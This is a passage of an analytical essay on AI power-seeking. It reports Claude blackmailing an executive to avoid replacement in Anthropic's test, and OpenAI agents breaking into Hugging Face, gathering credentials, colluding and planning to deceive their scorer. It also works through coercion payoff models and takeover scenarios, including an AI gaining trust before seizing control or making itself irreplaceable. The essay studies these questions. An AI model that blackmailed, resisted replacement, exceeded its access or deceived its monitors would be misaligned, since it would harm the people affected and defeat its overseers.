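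To test this explanation, researchers could keep the story but change what the threat would achieve. Suppose the emails still reveal the affair and the colleagues still mourn, but the executive has no power to stop the replacement. If Claude still threatened him, it would probably be following the plot. If it didn't, the original threat was a means of staying in place. Anthropic ran a different comparison, in which nobody planned to replace the model and the company's plans suited its assigned goal. Models then almost never resorted to blackmail. That result fits an instrumental motive, but it also fits Boudry's explanation, because removing the danger removed most of the drama.

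Anthropic also found that Claude resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the scenario was real and in about 7% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. This makes deliberate play-acting less likely, though a model could still be continuing a story without noting that the story is fiction.

Even a clear result from the changed scenario would leave some doubt, because an actor improvising the part of a sensible blackmailer would also drop a threat that couldn't work. The purpose might belong to the character and disappear in the next conversation. To predict what an AI will do, it helps to know how many situations bring that character out. Boudry himself advises against giving today's AI agents free access to email and bank accounts, because a model that plays a deceiver can do the same damage as one that intends to deceive.

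### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked a real company, Hugging Face, while OpenAI was testing how well they could exploit known software flaws. Three outside researchers, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their actions and private reasoning. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

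The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible. Agents given impossible tasks started looking for a way to pass anyway. They expected an automatic scorer to read the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began exchanging messages, and roughly 700 of them later joined the attack.

METR used AI systems to label the reasons that 100 of these agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

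| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| To explore because the opportunity was there | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned them the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they were supposed to exploit | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

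For about 60 of the agents, the main motive was to understand or reach the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or earlier attempts. Two-thirds of the agents sought credentials and infrastructure, which are forms of power. But none of the motive labels describes a wish for rank, admiration or control over people. METR also found that agents that planned to falsify their records nearly always aimed to deceive the scorer, and seldom wrote about hiding anything from humans.

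The agents had misunderstood the scorer. OpenAI's version didn't read their records, so they could have passed with answers they had already worked out by an unintended route. Like Louis, they acted on a false belief, and anyone who knew only how the scorer really worked would have found the attack pointless. To test whether this mistake explains the attack, researchers could tell fresh copies of the agents that their existing answers would pass, and see whether they still wanted to get into Hugging Face. METR couldn't try this on the model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

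One agent's behaviour gives some evidence about whether it wanted access only as a means. It had been coordinating hundreds of other agents and hoped that Hugging Face's computers might be connected to the test. When the agents it sent to check found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, as we would expect if access was only a means. METR cautions that the agent's record ends soon afterwards, so it may instead have run out of its computing budget.

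The same agent had become a leader in a way that would be unusual among people. It had set up the message board and had little budget left when a newcomer arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The founder sent the newcomer detailed notes and reasoned that the newcomer could "take over research". Michels's party officials came to regard their posts as their property, but this founder gave up its leading role within hours. It would soon have had to stop anyway, so it had less to lose by handing over than a politician does by retiring.

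The agents didn't cling to survival either. Some volunteered for experiments likely to end their own runs or ruin their chances of passing, because the results would help the others. Several of these volunteers thought they had already spoiled their chances. One, which still had a very large budget, wrote that its "own utility" might already be near zero and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Another hesitated and recorded an "emotional check" before apparently agreeing, a human-sounding phrase of the kind language models learn from people. An agent that values its run for the score it might earn has little reason to protect a run that can no longer earn one.

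A commenter on an investigator's post on the blog Planned Obsolescence thought the agents might just have been trying very hard to complete their tasks, and communicated and concealed things because it helped. This explains most of the attack, but not why agents gave up their own tasks for others, or why many shared discoveries that were of no use to them. An OpenAI researcher noted that the agents' training had sometimes required them to work together, which could have made them helpful to each other in general.

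It also doesn't fully explain why the agents often had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help. Many joined the break-in with a vague hope of finding something interesting. Gathering access in case it proves useful can be sensible when a task seems hopeless, but Turner's intrinsic power-seeking would look the same.

The numbers are also weaker evidence about motives than they appear. METR had no time to check the labels carefully, and GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack, did much of the analysis. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. The agents' written reasoning may leave out some of what drove them. An agent trained for months on tasks that reward gaining access to computers might seek access out of habit and then write down a reason.

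To find out, investigators would have to look at the training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a proper investigation should examine whether particular training caused the misbehaviour and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. METR's agreement with OpenAI covered neither question.

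## Would an AI that wants power only as a means win consent or use coercion?

If an AI wants power only as a means, it doesn't enjoy being admired or feared, so it would choose whichever of consent or coercion it expected to serve its goal better. It could win people's consent, so that they hire it, trust it or follow its advice, or it could coerce them by making threats or taking what they won't give. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did some of each. They broke into the company's computers, but they got help from each other by sharing what they had learned.

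### Comparing the two approaches

Imagine an AI that needs a company's computers. If it offers good work in return, the company will certainly lend it enough of them to be worth 60 units to its goal. If it seizes all of them, they are worth 100 units. If the attempt fails, the company cuts off its access and it loses 50. With a probability p of success, coercion is worth

100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50.

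This is more than 60 only if p is above 110/150, or about 73%. An AI with a 70% chance of success would therefore do better to ask, even though a seizure would probably work. More generally, if consent yields C, successful coercion yields S and failed coercion loses F, coercion pays when

p > (C + F)/(S + F).

The table shows how the threshold moves.

| Situation | Consent | Coercion succeeds | Coercion fails | Coercion pays above |
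|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60 | 100 | −50 | 73% |
| The company offers more | 90 | 100 | −50 | 93% |
| The company offers nothing | 0 | 100 | −50 | 33% |
| The company can retaliate harder | 60 | 100 | −200 | 87% |
| The computers need willing staff | 60 | 70 | −50 | 92% |

If consent yields 100 or more, coercion never pays, however certain the AI is of success.

An AI that depends on people has less to gain by fighting them. Today's systems need people to build chips, run power stations and repair data centres. Frightened or resentful workers may work slowly or hide what they know. Robots that could do this work would make coercion more attractive.

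The risk of retaliation could deter an AI from coercion, as it deters human bullies, whose victims can join forces against them. An AI on a single computer, which its owner could shut down, would risk more than one that had copied itself to computers in many countries.

Consent also takes time to earn. If the 60 units from consent arrive evenly over ten years but the developers will replace the AI after one, the AI gets only 6 of them and the threshold falls to 37%. In Anthropic's blackmail scenario, Claude had until five o'clock to prevent its replacement, so earning the executive's trust slowly would have been useless. Short deadlines don't always favour coercion, though, because an AI with little time may also have little use for more power.

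People will help with a goal they share and refuse to help with one that threatens them, but an AI whose goal they would reject can win their consent by hiding that goal. Deception doesn't fit neatly into either consent or coercion, because people aren't forced but don't know what they are really agreeing to. It can gain the AI as much as honest consent would until someone discovers it. Peaceful behaviour is therefore weak evidence that an AI's goals are harmless.

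### When people prefer dominance

People make a rough version of this comparison and often get it wrong. *Why Some Bosses Are Bullies* (Kilham, 2026) describes experiments by Dean Baltiansky and Daniel Ames in which participants played managers who had to persuade an employee to do a tedious task. The managers could earn money if the employee succeeded, and they chose between a friendly message and a threatening one. Those who saw the world as ruthlessly competitive chose the threat more often and expected it to damage the relationship less. Managers who used threats tended to underestimate how badly their employees reacted.

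In another experiment, Baltiansky and Ames asked managers to think about either the harm or the benefit that dominance might bring to the relationship. Those who thought about the harm chose dominance a third as often as those who thought about the benefit. The question may have hinted at what the researchers approved of, but the result suggests that many people use threats because they expect them to do little harm, rather than because they enjoy making them.

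People also prefer dominance when they think others must lose for them to gain. Andrews-Fearon and Davidai (2022), in *Is Status a Zero-Sum Game?*, ran ten studies with 3,372 people and found that those who believed this about status were more willing to use fear and intimidation to gain it, but no keener to earn respect. Davidai and Tepper (2023), in *The psychology of zero-sum beliefs*, describe the effect as causal. This fits the comparison above, because people have little reason to consent to someone's rise if it can only lower them.

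Zero-sum beliefs are more common when people feel threatened, when resources seem scarce and when people don't think carefully. Davidai and Tepper cite research in which negotiators who wrongly thought one side's gain had to be the other's loss overlooked deals that would have benefited both. They also report that working under an assertive leader makes people more likely to see success as zero-sum, so a domineering boss may encourage others to be domineering.

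Rank is zero-sum, since nobody can move from third place to second without displacing someone. Power often isn't, so an AI that doesn't care about rank should face fewer unavoidable contests than an ambitious person does. But if two AI systems need the same computers at the same time, their interests conflict however carefully they reason.

### When followers want a dominant leader

Coercion is also easier if bystanders approve of it. Kakkar and Sivanathan (2017), in *When the appeal of a dominant leader trumps a prestige leader*, investigated whether economic uncertainty makes people want dominant leaders. Their results are about which leaders people choose, not whether people use dominance themselves.

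On the day of the last presidential debate of 2016, Kakkar and Sivanathan asked 750 Americans whether they preferred Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton or neither. A separate group had rated Trump as more dominant than Clinton (5.51 against 4.71) and less prestigious (3.54 against 4.68). People in areas with more poverty, unemployment and empty housing were more likely to choose Trump over Clinton, even after the researchers adjusted for political views and income. But they were also more likely to choose neither candidate, and that association was almost as strong. Part of the result may therefore reflect discontent with Clinton rather than a preference for a dominant leader.

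A second study avoided this problem by asking 1,403 Americans what kind of leader they wanted for their own town. Those in poorer areas had a stronger preference for a dominant leader and a weaker preference for a prestigious one.

Kakkar and Sivanathan then analysed answers from 138,323 people in 69 countries. When unemployment rose, people were more favourable towards "a strong leader who does not have to bother with parliament and elections". They also felt less in control of their lives, which the researchers think is why a forceful leader appeals to them. But each one-unit rise in unemployment went with an increase in support for such a leader of only about 0.01 on a four-point scale, and the feeling of lost control accounted for only a few per cent of that increase.

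Hardship may also make people want firmer leadership of any kind. In the same international survey, people who had gone without food or worried about losing their jobs were more favourable towards a strong leader, but also towards letting experts make decisions. The distinction between dominance and prestige is also harder to apply to elections than to small groups. A leader who threatens outsiders can earn respect from the people he promises to protect. Trump's supporters, for example, voted for him freely, and many admired him.

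An AI that wants power only as a means could take advantage of a crisis to gain it through both consent and coercion. For example, a government might willingly give a military AI authority to coerce an enemy. The AI would then gain power from the government by consent and from the enemy by force. It would need to look decisive and useful, but it wouldn't need to enjoy dominating people.

### Trade and legal rights

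An agent can have purely practical reasons not to harm weaker ones. In Ethiopia, wolves hunt rodents among grazing gelada monkeys and usually ignore the monkeys' young, which would be easy prey. Biologists think the wolves find rodents more easily near the monkeys, so they gain more from being tolerated than from eating an infant.

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think people could give AI systems a similar reason to keep the peace. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they argue that today's law puts people and powerful AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking no matter what the other does, though both would be better off if neither attacked. They propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them.

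Suppose two sides each get 3 units if both keep the peace. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1. Each side does better by attacking, whether the other keeps the peace (5 instead of 3) or attacks (1 instead of 0). Both therefore attack, and each ends up with 1 instead of 3.

Now suppose that years of trade would bring each side another 5 units if peace lasted. Lasting peace is then worth 8, which is more than the 5 from a surprise attack. Attacking is still better if the other side is going to attack, so trade doesn't guarantee peace, but it makes trust worthwhile. If q is the probability that the other side will keep the peace, doing the same pays when

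8q > 5q + 1(1 − q),

which means that q must be above 25%. If trade brought only 2.5 units, q would have to be above 67%. The more the two sides gain from trade, the more distrust they can tolerate.

Legal rights matter because trade is difficult when one side can't enforce the bargain. A company could promise an AI computing time in return for a year's work and then break its promise. An AI that could own the computing time and sue for it would have more reason to do the work. Salib and Goldstein hope that humans and AI systems would start with small transactions that benefit both sides, then repeat them. Neither side would need to risk much at first, and each would lose future business by cheating. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, they point out that the law already gives such rights to corporations and states, which are powerful and aren't human either.

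Trade does not always prevent war between states. Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other before 1914 and went to war anyway. Trade prevents war only while both sides expect to gain more from trading than from fighting, and people may have less to offer AI in trade as it improves.

Economists would answer that even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with a less capable partner. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still does better to spend her time operating. But the weaker partner may not earn enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts after tractors and trucks arrived, but the work most of them could do was worth less than their feed, and the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Unlike horses, people can vote and own property, and they could live on what they own if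 AI systems continued to respect their property. An AI that didn't need human work might have little reason to respect it unless other AI systems, or governments with real power over it, enforced the law.

The proposal would also give AI systems a legal way to accumulate money. This would make a violent seizure of power less attractive, but it could leave people with less and less control even if nobody breaks a contract.

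### How consent can lead to a loss of control

In his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described one way people might come to give an AI power. A system that wanted influence would have reason to perform well in training so that it would be used, and developers might not be able to distinguish it from one that simply wanted to do its job. Once in use, it would offer good advice or run businesses efficiently, and people would reward it with more responsibility.

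Christiano thought such systems would keep cooperating while people could still replace them. Their incentives might change once people relied on them for almost everything. During a war or natural disaster, for example, enough systems might stop cooperating at once that people couldn't recover control.

In the earlier calculation, an AI needs a 73% chance of seizing power before coercion becomes its better option. It might begin with a 10% chance, which could rise to 90% if people let it manage their factories and power stations. It would then do better to use coercion, although its goal hasn't changed and it has behaved perfectly until then. In this case, winning consent is the first stage of a plan that later uses coercion. Christiano's argument depends on training producing systems that want influence, and developers might detect some of these systems from earlier, smaller failures.

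In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and his co-authors described a slower process that doesn't require any AI to want power. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems did most of the work, a government could collect its revenue from a few AI companies and defend itself with machines. It would then have less reason to care what its citizens wanted, as sometimes happens in countries that depend on oil revenue.

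People could agree to each step that gives an AI more power without ever agreeing to the final result. A hospital might let an AI schedule its nurses, then set its budget and then choose its managers, because patients did better each time. After ten years, nobody on the staff would know how to run the hospital without it. Members of the socialist parties Michels studied lost control of their expert officials in much the same way. Competition adds to the pressure, since a company that keeps its staff may lose business to one that replaces them with AI.

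Norway shows that the outcome isn't inevitable. It became rich from oil and remained a democracy, helped by strong institutions it had built before it found the oil. Voters who still have power could likewise decide in advance which decisions people must keep, or how to share the income from AI. But Kulveit and his co-authors worry that economic, political and cultural changes would reinforce each other. For example, a company that earns enormous sums from AI can use some of the money to influence the laws meant to restrain it.

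An AI that wanted power as a means could speed up this process by making itself hard to replace. People sometimes use the same tactic. Davidai and Tepper report that those who see status as zero-sum become less willing to help others succeed on their own, but no less willing to give help that keeps them dependent. An AI could write software that works well but that only it can maintain. Its users would be grateful for the software and would find it harder each year to replace the AI.

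### Would people be persuaded?

An AI can gain power through consent only if it is good at getting people to agree. In a June 2026 preprint, Kobi Hackenburg and his co-authors reported that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

The researchers told the AI systems to persuade people, so the results are evidence that the systems can do this, but they don't show whether a system would try to gain influence without being asked. Donating to a good cause is also a much smaller decision than giving an AI lasting control over a company.

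The better an AI is at persuasion, the more easily it can win consent and the less reason it has to coerce. But people can be persuaded of false things. In a 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on about 77,000 people in Britain and found that methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. An AI that wants consent only because it is useful has no reason to prefer honest persuasion unless honesty works better or the AI values it for another reason. Fact-checkers, rival AI systems and users who remember being misled all make dishonesty less effective.

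### The cost of betraying admirers

Prestige has generally proved more durable than dominance in groups of equals, which might give a sensible AI a reason to earn respect and then keep behaving well. People who want respect for its own sake have an extra reason, because they lose something they value if they betray their admirers and it becomes known, even if they will never need those people's help again. An AI that uses respect as a tool loses only what that respect would have brought it later.

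We can add these desires to the original example. A person who enjoys being admired might get another 20 units from consent, which raises the threshold for coercion from 73% to 87%. Someone who enjoys intimidating people might get another 20 from coercion whether or not it succeeds, which lowers the threshold to 60%. An AI with neither desire stays at 73%, so it is more willing to use coercion than the person who enjoys admiration and less willing than the one who enjoys intimidation.

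The difference grows once people are no longer useful. If consent brings the AI nothing more, it will use coercion whenever that has more than a 33% chance of success. The person who enjoys admiration still gets 20 units from it, so his threshold is 47%. This makes him safer than the AI, though his love of admiration alone won't always stop him from using coercion.

Wanting esteem is an imperfect safeguard in people too. Someone who only wants admiration loses nothing if no one discovers his betrayal, and con artists and corrupt politicians may keep their good reputations for years. Affection and conscience are better safeguards because they can make even a secret betrayal painful. An AI might have equivalents if training made it care about its users or about honesty for their own sake.

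Without such motives, an AI's good behaviour would depend on how long it expected to need people's trust, which might be a very long time. Millions of people may use copies of the same system, so if one copy were caught betraying someone, people could stop using all of them. But if the copies shared a goal, they would also have reason to wait and act together once losing trust no longer mattered to any of them.
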